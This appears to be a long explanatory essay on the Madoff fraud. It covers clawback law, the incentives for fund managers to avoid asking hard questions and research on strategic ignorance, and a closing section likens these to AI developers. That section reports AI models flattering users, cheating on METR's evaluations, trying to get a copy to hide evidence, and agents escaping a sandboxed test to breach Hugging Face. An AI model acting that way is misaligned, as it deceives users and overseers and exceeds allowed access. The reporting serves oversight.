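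Picard asked for permission to appeal immediately. Rakoff refused, pointing out that Picard could appeal if the bankruptcy court dismissed a complaint. Picard had to wait until 2019 for final judgments he could appeal. In the meantime, the bankruptcy court refused his request for more evidence about good faith.

Two of the dismissed cases show how much a defendant could suspect without being willfully blind under this test. The allegations appear in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *In re Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities LLC* (2021). They were unproven, but the judges had to assume they were true at that stage.

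The first case was against Citibank and a related company, which had lent money to a Madoff feeder fund and received about $343 million in repayments from June 2005 to March 2008. In March 2005 a Citi affiliate analyzed Madoff's returns and found that they appeared statistically impossible under his stated strategy. Leon Gross, a managing director there, studied them separately at Markopolos's request. He concluded that Madoff was not trading options and that "either the returns are not the returns or the strategy is not the strategy". When the affiliate met Madoff in November 2006, it did not prepare questions about its main suspicions. It insisted that the feeder fund's contract protect Citi against losses from fraud at BLMIS and rejected another deal that lacked this protection.

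In the second case, Picard sued Legacy Capital, an investment company run by Jimmy Mayer and his son Rafael. Rafael sat on the committee that oversaw Renaissance's Meritage fund, and he received its skeptical analysis and emails about Madoff in 2003. Picard says Rafael was the only member who objected when Renaissance decided to withdraw, and that he persuaded the committee to delay withdrawing half the investment. Legacy bought that half in July 2004. If that is true, Renaissance may have sold only half at first partly because of Rafael's objection, and not just because its staff could not agree on how worried to be.

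Legacy then asked Khronos, a firm that Rafael had founded with his brother David, to investigate Madoff. Khronos found that the trades were statistically impossible and that Madoff lacked a capable auditor. The brothers did not let Khronos's other staff see Legacy's account statements.

Bernstein, who also handled Merkin's case, held that neither set of allegations plausibly showed willful blindness. The rulings are surprising, especially for Citi, which had evidently thought about the fraud it demanded protection against, but lenders ask for protection against many risks they consider unlikely. The Mayers did investigate, although they kept the work within the family. Both cases show how hard it was to establish that someone thought the fraud highly probable when all he had done was continue doing business with Madoff.

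### The return to inquiry notice

On 30 August 2021 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit revived both cases. The three judges held that inquiry notice, not willful blindness, determines good faith in a brokerage liquidation, as in an ordinary bankruptcy. They also held that the defendant has to plead good faith.

The appeals court started from what "good faith" meant when Congress passed the Bankruptcy Code in 1978. Legal dictionaries of the time defined it to include not knowing facts that ought to make a person inquire. Courts had used the term this way for decades in cases about debtors who hid their property. In a 1914 case, Judge Learned Hand wrote that the question was whether a reasonable man would have inquired, and what he would have found, rather than what the recipient had personally believed. Every other federal appeals court that had considered the issue used the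 same standard.

The judges then rejected Rakoff's argument from securities law. SIPA applies the Bankruptcy Code to the extent it is consistent with "this chapter", which Rakoff had taken to mean the securities laws in general. The judges read the phrase to mean SIPA itself, which protects the customers of failed brokerages. Even if the phrase did include the rules against securities fraud, those rules do not always require willful blindness, since appeals courts have accepted recklessness.

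The judges set out a test with three steps:

1. Find out which facts the recipient actually knew.
2. Decide whether those facts would have led a reasonable person in the recipient's position to investigate a possible fraud.
3. Decide whether a diligent investigation would have discovered it.

Under the first step, a customer who had never heard of the options problem does not have to justify failing to research it. This answers the complaint that inquiry notice punishes people for failing to see what is obvious only in hindsight. The second step depends on who the recipient is, so a feeder fund's risk officer and a dentist who received the same statement may have different duties. The judges left courts to decide case by case how an ordinary investor could investigate a broker.

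At the third step, defendants can argue that asking would have achieved nothing, because Madoff deceived the SEC and his staff forged records. That argument is plausible for a manager who could have asked only Madoff, but much less so for one who could have contacted an outside party, such as a bank that had supposedly sold options to Madoff.

Judge Steven Menashi agreed with the result but called it potentially counterintuitive. Citi had received repayment of a loan, and Legacy had got back money it had invested. Normally a trustee can recover payment of a genuine debt only if the insolvent firm made it shortly before the bankruptcy, usually within 90 days. That limit applies even if the creditor knew that the firm was failing. The presumption that every payment from a Ponzi scheme is fraudulent extends the period to two years. Menashi thought this use of the law was questionable, but neither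 Citi nor Legacy had challenged it.

Citi asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, and the Court refused in February 2022. The case then went back to the bankruptcy court, because the appeals judges had decided which test applied but not whether Citi passed it.

### One manager under three standards

Suppose a manager's fund deposited $100 million with Madoff in 2001, then withdrew $60 million in 2004 and $70 million in 2007. It took out $30 million more than it put in. If the 2004 withdrawal counts as a return of deposits, the 2007 withdrawal consisted of the remaining $40 million of deposits and $30 million of fictitious profits.

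In 2003 the manager's analyst told her that the options market was too small for the trades on the fund's statements, and that Madoff's auditor was a one-man firm. She thought there was about a one in four chance that the trades were invented, but that front-running was more likely. She could have asked for the name of an options dealer and called the dealer, but she did not pursue the matter.

- **Actual knowledge:** She did not know that there were no trades, so the safe harbor protects the $60 million from 2004.
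- **Willful blindness:** No court has said what percentage makes a "high probability", but one in four is hard to describe that way. Under the rule in *Katz*, the fund keeps its deposits and returns only the $30 million of profits.
- **Inquiry notice:** She knew two facts that would have led a reasonable fund manager to investigate, and calling a dealer would probably have exposed the fraud. The fund must return the whole $70 million from 2007.

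The 2021 decision therefore costs this fund $40 million, though her conduct and beliefs have not changed. The table shows what the fund would owe if her state of mind had been different when it made both withdrawals.

| What the manager thought | Under *Katz* and *Cohmad* | Since 2021 | Since 2021, if willful blindness counts as actual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| She had heard nothing suspicious | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
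| She saw a one in four chance of invented trades and let it drop | $30 million | $70 million | $70 million |
| She was almost sure the trades were invented and told her analyst to stop looking | $70 million | $70 million | $130 million |
| She knew there were no trades | $130 million | $130 million | $130 million |

These sums cover only the fund's withdrawals. Picard can also pursue a manager personally for fees paid out of those withdrawals, as he did when he sued Khronos for $6.6 million.

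### Whether willful blindness counts as knowledge

The two right-hand columns differ only for the manager who was almost sure. The outcome for her older $60 million withdrawal depends on a question that the Second Circuit has not settled, according to Picard's January 2026 brief. He cites at least three cases, from 2012, 2014 and 2020, in which the court's judges noted the question and left it open.

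Courts that treat willful blindness as knowledge often reason from criminal law. A person can go to prison for helping a fraud that he consciously avoided confirming, so it would be odd to require more proof in a civil suit. One court called the difference between willful blindness and knowledge "at most minuscule". *Global-Tech* also supports this view, because the Supreme Court allowed willful blindness to establish knowledge in a civil case.

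Picard also argues, against Rakoff's reasoning in *Cohmad*, that a jury could find that the partners at Fairfield Greenwich had a duty to investigate Madoff. Rakoff relied on the principle that customers need not investigate their brokers, but the partners were investing other people's money, and investors relied on what they said about Madoff.

The argument for requiring actual knowledge is that the safe harbor gives way because a customer who knows there are no trades also knows that his withdrawal is not a securities transaction. A customer who thinks this is 90% likely still believes that the payment may be real, and Congress wanted people to be able to rely on such payments. Criminal law uses willful blindness to decide whether a person deserves blame, which is a different question. The argument is reasonable, but it leaves the manager $60 million better off for telling her analyst to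 stop than she would be if she had let him finish and learned the truth before withdrawing the money.

The dispute may matter less in practice, because a jury can infer actual knowledge from indirect evidence. Picard compares the Fairfield case with a lawsuit over Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In that case, a judge ruled that a trial should decide what several banks knew. The evidence included employees' emails and testimony acknowledging that Enron's accounts were fraudulent. Those emails are more direct than most of Picard's evidence against the Fairfield partners. If a jury concluded that the partners strongly suspected Madoff of fraud but did not know, the outcome of the dispute would determine whether Picard could recover four more years of payments.

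### What Picard has recovered and what remains in court

By 31 March 2026 Picard had recovered $15.4 billion and paid customers about the same amount, counting advances from SIPC. Every customer with an allowed claim of up to about $1.824 million had received all of it, and the other 744 customers had received almost 73% of theirs, in addition to any advances. SIPC had also paid about $2.8 billion in administrative costs, so none of the legal bills came out of the money he recovered.

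The trustee still had five active cases involving feeder funds, including those against Fairfield Greenwich, HSBC and UBS. He also reported on eight lawsuits over money that had passed through a feeder fund to somebody else, with defendants including Citibank, Nomura and BNP Paribas. A dispute about whether he could pursue payments between foreign companies delayed many such suits. The bankruptcy court dismissed about 70 of them entirely in 2016, and the Second Circuit reversed the rulings behind those dismissals in 2019.

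Some feeder funds have tried to recover money themselves. In the case where the Second Circuit considered what Citco had known, Fairfield Sentry's liquidators argued in effect that the fund had overpaid investors who cashed out, because their shares were worth far less than the stated price. The court held that the safe harbor protected about $6 billion of these withdrawals. In October 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear the liquidators' appeal, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

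This does not end Picard's lawsuits over money that left through feeder funds. The safe harbor has an exception for deliberate fraud in the two years before a bankruptcy, and he relies on it to recover the payments that BLMIS made in that period. Some investors who are now safe from the liquidators may still have to prove their good faith to him.

### What settlements establish

Many of the best-known disputes settled before a court could decide what anyone knew. A settlement sets how much the defendant will pay and which claims the trustee gives up, but it does not normally include a finding about the defendant's state of mind. Even a large payment is weak evidence that the defendant knew of the fraud, because the defendant may owe much of the money without having known.

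In March 2012, the Mets' owners agreed to pay $162 million to settle, almost twice the roughly $83 million in profits that Picard claimed for the last two years. They may have feared that a jury would find them willfully blind. They could also have lost several more years of profits without any proof of bad faith, because no appeals court had yet ruled on the safe harbor in Picard's cases. We can't tell from the amount which risk they were paying to avoid.

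The settlement also prevented an appeal that could have tested Rakoff's view of good faith nine years earlier. Under his rule, a fund manager who settled in 2016 could assume that Picard would have to prove willful blindness to recover any deposits. A manager who settled in 2022 could no longer assume this, so two managers who had ignored the same warnings might have paid very different amounts.

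A settlement can establish what a defendant knew if it includes admissions. JPMorgan admitted in its agreement with prosecutors that its employees had doubts about Madoff, whereas Merkin's settlement with Picard left open whether he had been willfully blind.

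## Why not asking paid: the cases compared

Most of the cases settled, so the best clues to what people believed are what they earned from Madoff, what they stood to lose, and how they responded to warnings. In the last column of the table, "dupe" means someone who believed Madoff, "avoider" means someone who suspected fraud but avoided finding proof, and "accomplice" means someone who knew about the fraud.

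| | Income from Madoff | Own money at risk | Warnings | A check they could have made | What they did | Probable place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairfield Greenwich's partners | Over $800 million in fees, 2002–08 | About $34 million, by their own account | Citco from 2000, the 2001 articles, Berman in 2008 | Calling an options dealer | Stayed, and took their questions to Madoff | Between dupe and avoider |
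| Ezra Merkin | $470 million in fees, by New York's count | $110 million with his family, by his own account | Teicher in 1992, then Ehrenkranz, Nash and others | Confirming trades outside BLMIS | Stayed, and told others not to ask | Avoider |
| The Mets' owners | $34 million expected for 2002 | Most of their liquid assets | Harrington in 2003, Merrill Lynch later | Letting Harrington question Madoff | Stayed, and borrowed to invest more | Dupe, perhaps with some avoidance |
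| La Villehuchet | Fees for placing clients' money | His own and his family's money | Markopolos's team | Having someone rework Markopolos's figures | Stayed | Probably dupe |
| JPMorgan | Earnings on Madoff's main account and on notes | Up to $250 million | Its own staff from 1993, a Ponzi rumor in 2007 | Reading the account's statements | Withdrew most of its money and told the British authorities | None of the three: it suspected and got out |
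| HSBC | Custody fees | $1 billion, by its own account | KPMG's lists of risks in 2006 and 2008 | Getting share records straight from DTC | Stayed on as custodian | Careless dupe, unless Picard proves more |
| Renaissance | An average return of 12.16% a year | 80% of one year's profits | A former trader's story in 2003 | Comparing trades with market volume | Made the check and sold in stages | None of the three: it asked and left |

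Nobody in the table is down as an accomplice, though Picard would put Fairfield Greenwich's partners there.

Renaissance and JPMorgan's London desk, which both got out, were protecting their own money, while Fairfield Greenwich and Merkin lived on fees they charged other people. Seven cases can't establish a rule, and the Mets' owners and HSBC stayed despite having plenty at stake. Still, the difference is large enough to justify calculating how much a fee earner would have lost by asking a hard question.

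### The price of a hard question

Suppose a fund manager puts the chance that Madoff is a fraud at p. She earns fees of F a year and expects them to last T more years. If Madoff is honest, a hard question has a chance q of ending the account, because he might take offense and send the money back. If the fraud collapses while she is still invested, she personally loses L.

If she never asks, she collects F × T and loses L with probability p. If she asks and Madoff is a fraud, she finds out, saves L and gives up the fees. If she asks and he is honest, she keeps the fees with probability 1 − q. Comparing the two, asking pays only if

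p × L > [p + (1 − p) × q] × F × T

The left side is the loss she can expect to avoid by asking, and the right side is the fees she can expect to give up, either because the fraud was real or because she insulted an honest man.

With invented figures of p = 0.2, q = 0.3, F = $200 million and T = 5 years, the fees at stake are $1 billion. The bracket comes to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, so the right side is $440 million. L must therefore exceed $440 million ÷ 0.2, or $2.2 billion, and few fund managers have that much to lose.

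The result changes as follows if she becomes more suspicious and the other figures stay the same.

| Chance she gives to fraud | Personal loss needed before asking pays |
|---|---|
| 5% | $6.7 billion |
| 20% | $2.2 billion |
| 50% | $1.3 billion |
| 90% | $1.03 billion |
| 100% | $1 billion |

The threshold never drops below F × T, even as additional warnings raise p. A manager who would personally lose less than her future fees therefore has no financial reason to ask, however suspicious she becomes.

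On rough real figures, Fairfield Greenwich's partners were far below it. Fees of $800 million over seven years are about $114 million a year, so five more years would have brought in about $570 million. The $34 million they say they had invested is 6% of that. Merkin was much closer. Ascot's fees were about $25.5 million a year by 2008, or $128 million over five years, and he claimed $110 million of family money in his funds.

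An investor's calculation is very different because he can earn most of the same income elsewhere. Suppose he has $100 million with Madoff at 12% and could get 8% from another manager. His F is only the extra $4 million a year, or $20 million over five years, and his L is the whole $100 million. With q still at 0.3, asking is worthwhile once he thinks the chance of fraud is above about 7%. This fits Renaissance, which asked, but not the Mets' owners, who had most of their liquid assets with Madoff and still did not press him.

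### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the clients' losses because it describes only the manager's financial incentive, but most people would give those losses some weight. If Fairfield Greenwich's partners had counted each dollar on their clients' statements as ten cents of their own, L would have grown by about $720 million, more than 20 times what they had invested themselves.

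The formula also ignores how the law affects the decision to ask. It assumes that a manager who discovers the fraud leaves, because staying would make her an accomplice and could send her to prison. That threat discourages managers from joining a fraud, but it also makes it more dangerous to learn the answer. Clawbacks encourage asking if the manager expects them. If the partners had thought that a collapse would also cost them the $800 million in past fees, and that coming forward would let them keep it, asking would have paid once they put the chance of fraud at about 40%. Contracts can reduce L, which gives a firm less reason to ask. Citco asked Fairfield Sentry to release it from liability for anything BLMIS did, and Citi insisted on protection against fraud at BLMIS.

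The value of q also depends on the kind of check. Madoff might throw out a client who demanded an audit, but he would never hear about a client who compared the prices on her statements with the day's trading range. For a private check, q is zero, and in the invented example the threshold at p = 0.2 drops from $2.2 billion to $1 billion. It drops no further because the manager still loses her fees if the check turns up a fraud.

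A fraud would also end sooner than an honest business. Suppose the manager thinks a fraudulent Madoff has six months left, while an honest one would pay her for five years. If she puts the chance of fraud at 20%, she still needs $1.3 billion at risk before asking pays, mostly because she might annoy an honest Madoff. At 90%, she needs only $133 million. So a manager who had long been suspicious would have had much more reason to act in the autumn of 2008, when investors everywhere wanted cash. Fairfield Greenwich sent Madoff its 40 questions that September, and JPMorgan pressed for the names of his counterparties in October, though a frightened market would have made honest managers ask too.

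For the largest feeder, Fairfield Sentry, the formula overstates the benefit of asking. It assumes that the manager can withdraw her money, but the fund had $7.2 billion on its statements in October 2008 and Madoff's main account held about $3 billion. Withdrawing everything would have brought the fraud down before the fund was paid.

No document shows anyone in these cases doing this arithmetic. But people often respond to an incentive without spelling it out, even to themselves, and economists have tested how they do it.

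### Experiments on strategic ignorance

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had one player choose between two options that also set a stranger's pay. Option A paid the chooser $6 and option B paid $5. In the open version, choosers could see that A paid the stranger $1 and B paid the stranger $5, and 74% chose B.

In the hidden version, a coin flip had already decided whether A or B was better for the stranger. The chooser could find out by clicking a button, which was free, but 44% did not click. In the games where A did hurt the stranger, only 37% chose B, half the share in the open version. In those games, 75% of the choosers who had clicked and seen the harm chose B, while everyone who had not clicked chose A.

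Economists call this strategic ignorance, which means declining free information that would make a selfish choice harder to justify. The chooser would feel bad about taking the extra dollar from somebody, but finds it easier to take one that might be harmless.

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, suspected that the button itself discouraged people from asking, since clicking took effort and delayed the payment, and doing nothing may feel more innocent than doing harm. They replaced it with two folders, one marked to reveal the stranger's pay and one marked not to, so that both choices took the same effort. They also arranged the payments so that even the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. The share of generous choices fell from 78% to 22%. The sample was tiny (54 students, half of whom only received money), but the result was at least as strong as the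 original.

The pooled evidence is weaker but still clear. In *Ignorance by choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) analyzed 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in games of this type. They found that 40% avoided the information and that generous choices fell by 15.6 percentage points. Writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Linh Vu gives the drop as 55% to 39% and explains why she thinks some of the ignorance was deliberate. Participants who chose to look were 7 points more generous than those the experimenters told. If people had skipped the information only because they were distracted or confused, those who looked would have been a random mix, no more generous than those who were told.

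People avoid information only partly to protect their image. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2021) added a version in which the chooser divided money between two strangers and received none of it. Nobody in that position needs an excuse for being selfish, so a wish to look good can't be the reason for not looking. Many people still didn't look. Over four studies with 4,626 subjects, they attributed at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance to people protecting their image. The rest could come from laziness, inattention, confusion, a dislike of choosing between people, or fear of bad news.

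The SEC's staff were in roughly that third position. They had no share in Madoff's fees, yet they did not send the letter to the European banks. The experiment and the SEC's record both suggest that failing to ask is, by itself, poor evidence of a guilty motive.

How the choice is presented also matters. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, reviewed 14 studies and found that the share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73%. Fewer people avoid information when it is easy to get. In one experiment they describe, ignorance was most common when it was the default, less common when everybody had to choose, and least common when the information appeared unless the chooser refused it. Ignorance was the default at a feeder fund, where nobody had to confirm each quarter that they had chosen not to call an options dealer.

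These games still differ greatly from the Madoff case. The chooser can lose nothing by staying ignorant, whereas the Fairfield partners and Merkin could lose their savings. The extra dollar is trivial, and the decision takes a minute rather than 18 years. *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, a newer study by Epperson and Gerster, left the laboratory to test what university canteen customers did after seeing evidence about intensive farming. Those who would rather not have seen it reacted most strongly, but the effect vanished within two weeks. If professionals are similar, a warning could alarm someone like Jeffrey Tucker in May 2001 and still have little effect on what he did afterwards.

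### How denial spreads in a group

Fairfield Greenwich had 16 shareholders, all of whom could have read the skeptical articles. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models how a whole group can ignore bad news that every member has seen.

The members work on a shared project that may turn out well or badly, and they all receive the same early sign of which it will be. When the sign is bad, each member can face it and stop working, or explain it away and carry on. Explaining it away lets them look forward to success instead of dreading failure, but it hurts them later, because they have kept working on something they should have dropped.

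In an example with invented numbers, each member gains 1 from a good project and loses 1 from a bad one if everybody works. One-fifth of a member's result depends on his own work and the rest on his colleagues' work. The effort of working lowers his payoff by 0.1. Before the bad news arrives, the members think there is a 90% chance that the project is good. Anticipating a result matters to them a quarter as much as getting it.

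| | Colleagues face the news | Colleagues explain it away |
|---|---|---|
| Result he expects if he faces it too | 0 | −0.8 |
| Result he expects if he explains it away | 1 | 0.8 |
| Value of the hope (a quarter of the difference) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Cost of working on a bad project | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| What he does | Faces it | Explains it away |

He gives up 0.1 in effort and bears his own fifth of the loss. The expected result in the right-hand column is 0.8 rather than 1 because a member of a group that always explains bad news away knows his optimism doesn't mean much, so he falls back on the original 90%.

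The same person therefore reacts to the same news in opposite ways, depending on his colleagues. If they carry on with a bad project, they make his future worse, so the truth becomes more painful to accept. Bénabou calls this the Mutually Assured Delusion principle. It doesn't depend on him copying their judgment, since they know nothing he doesn't. It applies only when the others' optimism does harm. On a sports team, a teammate's misplaced confidence still helps, so the truth becomes easier to bear and denial tends not to spread.

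Bénabou's general condition for a group to be able to settle into either pattern is (1 − h) × (G + B) < (1 − a) × B, where h is the chance of good news, G is what a good project is worth, B is what a bad one costs, and a is the share of a member's result that depends on himself. In the example, this is 0.2 < 0.8. Both patterns are possible there only if the weight members put on anticipation is also between about 0.19 and 0.30. Members who give it less weight always face the news, and those who give it more always explain it away.

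Several of Bénabou's predictions seem to fit feeder funds. He predicts that denial is more likely in a close group whose members depend on the same outcome and have few ways out. It spreads down from the leaders, because staff suffer more from a boss's mistakes than the boss does from theirs. People who have already committed themselves don't want to hear from a dissenter. At Fairfield Greenwich, the owners depended on one account, every new client made a collapse more expensive, and by Berman's account Tucker asked him to leave his opinions out of his reports. At Sterling, Saul Katz became angry when Noreen Harrington said the returns might be fiction.

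But the model shows only that collective denial could have sustained itself, and the partners would have behaved in much the same way if they had simply believed Madoff. Full denial also doesn't fit some of the evidence, since Vijayvergiya wrote down fraud as a risk and checked Madoff's explanations with his own calculations.

The model does weaken the managers' argument that their own investments prove they were sincere, because people who have talked themselves out of a suspicion also leave their money in. Bénabou cites a study of mid-level managers who packaged mortgages for sale during the American housing bubble. Although they worked closest to the bad news, they were more likely than property lawyers or financial analysts covering other industries to buy a house at the peak, and slower to sell when prices fell.

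### Trust between people who know each other

A simpler possibility is that many of these people trusted Madoff because someone they trusted did. *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and Waymire, 2015) examines schemes that the SEC had prosecuted. It found that Ponzi schemes were more common in US states where people are more trusting. Schemes tended to last longer or take in more when the organizer shared a community with the victims or paid outsiders to recruit them. Both were true of Madoff, although the typical scheme in the study was far smaller than his and lasted about four years.

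The best records of how such trust spreads come from Wincapita, a Finnish Ponzi scheme that ran from 2003 to 2008. It claimed to profit from sports betting and later currency trading, and took in more than €100 million from over 10,000 members. People could join only by a member's invitation. In *How Do Investment Ideas Spread through Social Interaction?*, Rantala (2016) used police interviews with more than 3,000 investors to trace who had invited whom. Most joined after their inviter had already made a profit. Inviters usually had higher incomes than the people they brought in, by a median of €9,450 a year. In *Keeping Up with the Ponzis*, Rantala (2017) found that people invested more when their inviter was richer, older and better educated than they were.

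Ordinary investors who recruited others were credited with 20% of the profits on their recruits' investments, the same percentage that Fairfield Greenwich charged as its performance fee. The police concluded that only the organizer knew the full truth, so a person could earn commission on the fraud and also be one of its victims.

In September 2007 a television journalist suggested that Wincapita might be a Ponzi scheme. Many investors told the police that the report had strengthened their faith in Wincapita, because the authorities took no visible action afterwards and they assumed that somebody had investigated the scheme and found it sound. Madoff's investors reasoned the same way about the SEC after the articles of 2001. This reasoning is sensible for anyone who believes that regulators act on press reports, even though it looks like denial.

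Researchers can sometimes tell real belief from pretense by looking at other parts of a person's life. In *Household Responses to Phantom Riches*, Knüpfer, Rantala and colleagues (2023) found that Ponzi investors' income began to fall when they joined, well before the collapse. This suggests that they believed the profits were real and felt rich enough to work less.

Distrust spread through the same connections. In *Trust Busting*, Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018) found that after Madoff's arrest, people who lived near his victims withdrew about $363 billion from investment advisers unconnected to him. They estimate that the victims' own losses explain less than 5% of this. The withdrawals were concentrated in areas with large Jewish populations, the community from which Madoff drew many of his clients. Advisers who also helped their clients with financial planning lost less, perhaps because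 those clients knew them better. The study covers private investors, not feeder funds, but it suggests that these investors' confidence in an adviser depended heavily on the people around them and little on the adviser's own records.

### Calculation, self-deception or trust

A manager who stays silent by calculation knows that he is suspicious and has decided that he would lose too much by getting an answer. A manager who deceives himself was suspicious but has talked himself out of it. A trusting manager was never seriously suspicious. The three should behave differently.

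| Evidence | Calculation | Self-deception | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own money | He keeps it small or takes it out | He leaves it in | He leaves it in |
| Private notes | They weigh the risk, or tell staff to stop looking | They record a worry, then quick reassurance | They treat the profits as real |
| A check that Madoff would never hear about | He makes it secretly, or avoids it for fear of the law | He avoids it | He makes it if somebody suggests it |
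| Other people's checks | He blocks them | He blocks them or takes offense | He allows them unless Madoff objects |
| A sudden rise in what he could lose | He asks or leaves | He may cling harder | He carries on |

These explanations can apply together. In the invented example, a manager who gives fraud only a 5% chance needs $6.7 billion at risk before asking makes financial sense, so somebody who mostly trusts Madoff has the strongest financial reason to avoid annoying him.

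That mixture seems to describe Fairfield Greenwich best. The partners treated the profits as real in private emails, yet Tucker discouraged Citco from bothering Madoff. If his 2001 visit to BLMIS happened as he says, he settled a serious worry with very little evidence, which looks like self-deception. If he made it up, that would be calculation or worse. The building's visitor records are therefore better evidence of his state of mind than the size of his fees.

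Of these cases, Merkin's looks most like calculation. His email after the Bayou fraud shows that he knew what to ask, and he had discouraged others from asking it about Madoff. But a cold calculator would have reduced his family's investment, and "I've made my peace with Bernie" sounds more like a man who had stopped arguing with himself. Dated records of his family's deposits and withdrawals would help settle the question. Withdrawals after September 2005, when he sent the email, would suggest calculation, while deposits would suggest that he had convinced himself.

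The Mets' owners had strong financial reasons to ask, so calculation is a poor explanation for why they didn't. They gave banks Madoff's statements as security and borrowed to invest more with him, much as the Finnish investors gave up wages. Friendship and years of smooth profits explain most of their behavior. Self-deception is possible after 2003, but we would need evidence that Harrington's analysis worried Katz before he dismissed it, and the record shows only that it made him angry.

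La Villehuchet, who earned fees and had his family's money in the fraud, most resembles the Wincapita recruiters. Any emails in which he discussed Markopolos's figures with colleagues would be better evidence than anything his friends or critics have said since.

JPMorgan's London desk neither trusted Madoff nor deceived itself, because its analyst put his doubts in writing and the traders acted on them. Its calculation served the bank well. Larson and Capra saw similar behavior in a few of their students, who looked at what the stranger would receive and then took the extra dollar anyway. But the desk's calculation doesn't explain why nobody alerted New York, since JPMorgan's compliance officers had little to gain by keeping quiet. Inattention and laziness, which Exley and Kessler include in their list of motives, fit the officers better.

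HSBC is the hardest case to classify, because little of what its custody staff wrote to one another is public. An email saying that nobody had time to act on KPMG's advice would suggest carelessness, while concern that Madoff might object would suggest calculation. Picard's case against the bank is still open, so any such emails may yet become public.

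## When the trusted and profitable party is an AI system

Fairfield Greenwich earned its fees from Madoff and judged him mostly by records that he supplied. A company that sells or relies on an AI system can end up in a similar position. The system brings in money, investigating a doubt about it takes time and may reduce sales, and much of the evidence about what it did is text that it produced. The analogy is between incentives and does not require anyone to be a swindler. HSBC's custody staff, for example, may only have been careless. If the analogy holds, developers and customers would tend to drop doubts about a profitable system and to check it against its own output. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published enough about their own mistakes and measurements to allow a partial test.

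### A launch with good numbers

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated tests had generally looked good, and so had its A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and measures how they react. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the choice between holding the update back on those impressions alone and launching it. OpenAI launched it, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

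The update's good A/B test results partly reflected its training, because the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests also count those ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. No test before launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing it as a risk in GPT-4o for some time.

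This is weak evidence for the analogy. The testers were mostly bothered by tone and style, and none of them made an accusation as specific as the one Noreen Harrington made to the owners of the Mets. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday after the launch and began restoring the old version on the Monday. It probably lost little by doing so, because the old version still worked. A feeder fund that gave up Madoff had nothing comparable to go back to.

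### Scores that depend on the scorer

METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR mainly measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) detected cheating by this model more often than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions to expose the tests METR would grade it with. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

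| How METR counts the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tests can measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. A customer who saw only which tasks the model passed would get the highest one, much as Madoff's clients saw a balance but not how he had arrived at it. METR could see how the model had passed, and it publicly reported the problem. But it had to rely partly on other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

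METR found the misbehavior partly reassuring. OpenAI had told it about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR reasoned that a company that catches and reports such things would probably catch worse ones. It would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to evade detection. Markopolos had a similar reason for distrusting a manager who almost never lost money. A future model might also misbehave less because OpenAI had fixed the problem. METR wrote that outsiders cannot tell which has happened without deep access to the company's internal systems.

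Anthropic has faced the same difficulty in measuring itself. In *When AI builds itself*, the company argued that public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. In September 2026 it published an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. The index runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works alone. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude did 26% of the work at that level in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic compiled the figures from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

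Anthropic disclosed that its own models had made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. It is hard to say whether Anthropic would prefer the number to be too high or too low. A high figure advertises the product, but it also supports the company's case that frontier AI needs more outside scrutiny. The more ordinary danger is that a model credits Claude with a person's work. Anthropic could test this with little effort by asking the staff who did a random sample of the tasks to rate them too.

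Anthropic also uses automated systems to supervise the roughly 30,000 agents on its main internal platform. Agents are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. One system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach people. No company could have people read every transcript, but if the automated reviewers have a blind spot, the 50 that people see won't reveal it.

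### What OpenAI had noticed before the Hugging Face breach

On 26 June 2026, the day METR published its evaluation, agents in one of OpenAI's own tests took over an internal server. Two weeks later, other agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out through Artifactory, the internal server they could install software from.

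OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. Its staff had seen signs of trouble at least three times before the breach of 11 to 13 July.

| When | What agents had done | What staff noticed | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Left messages for one another on Artifactory and reached the internet | An internal team saw examples of both | OpenAI's account records no response |
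| 27 June | Taken over Artifactory the day before | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents who were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
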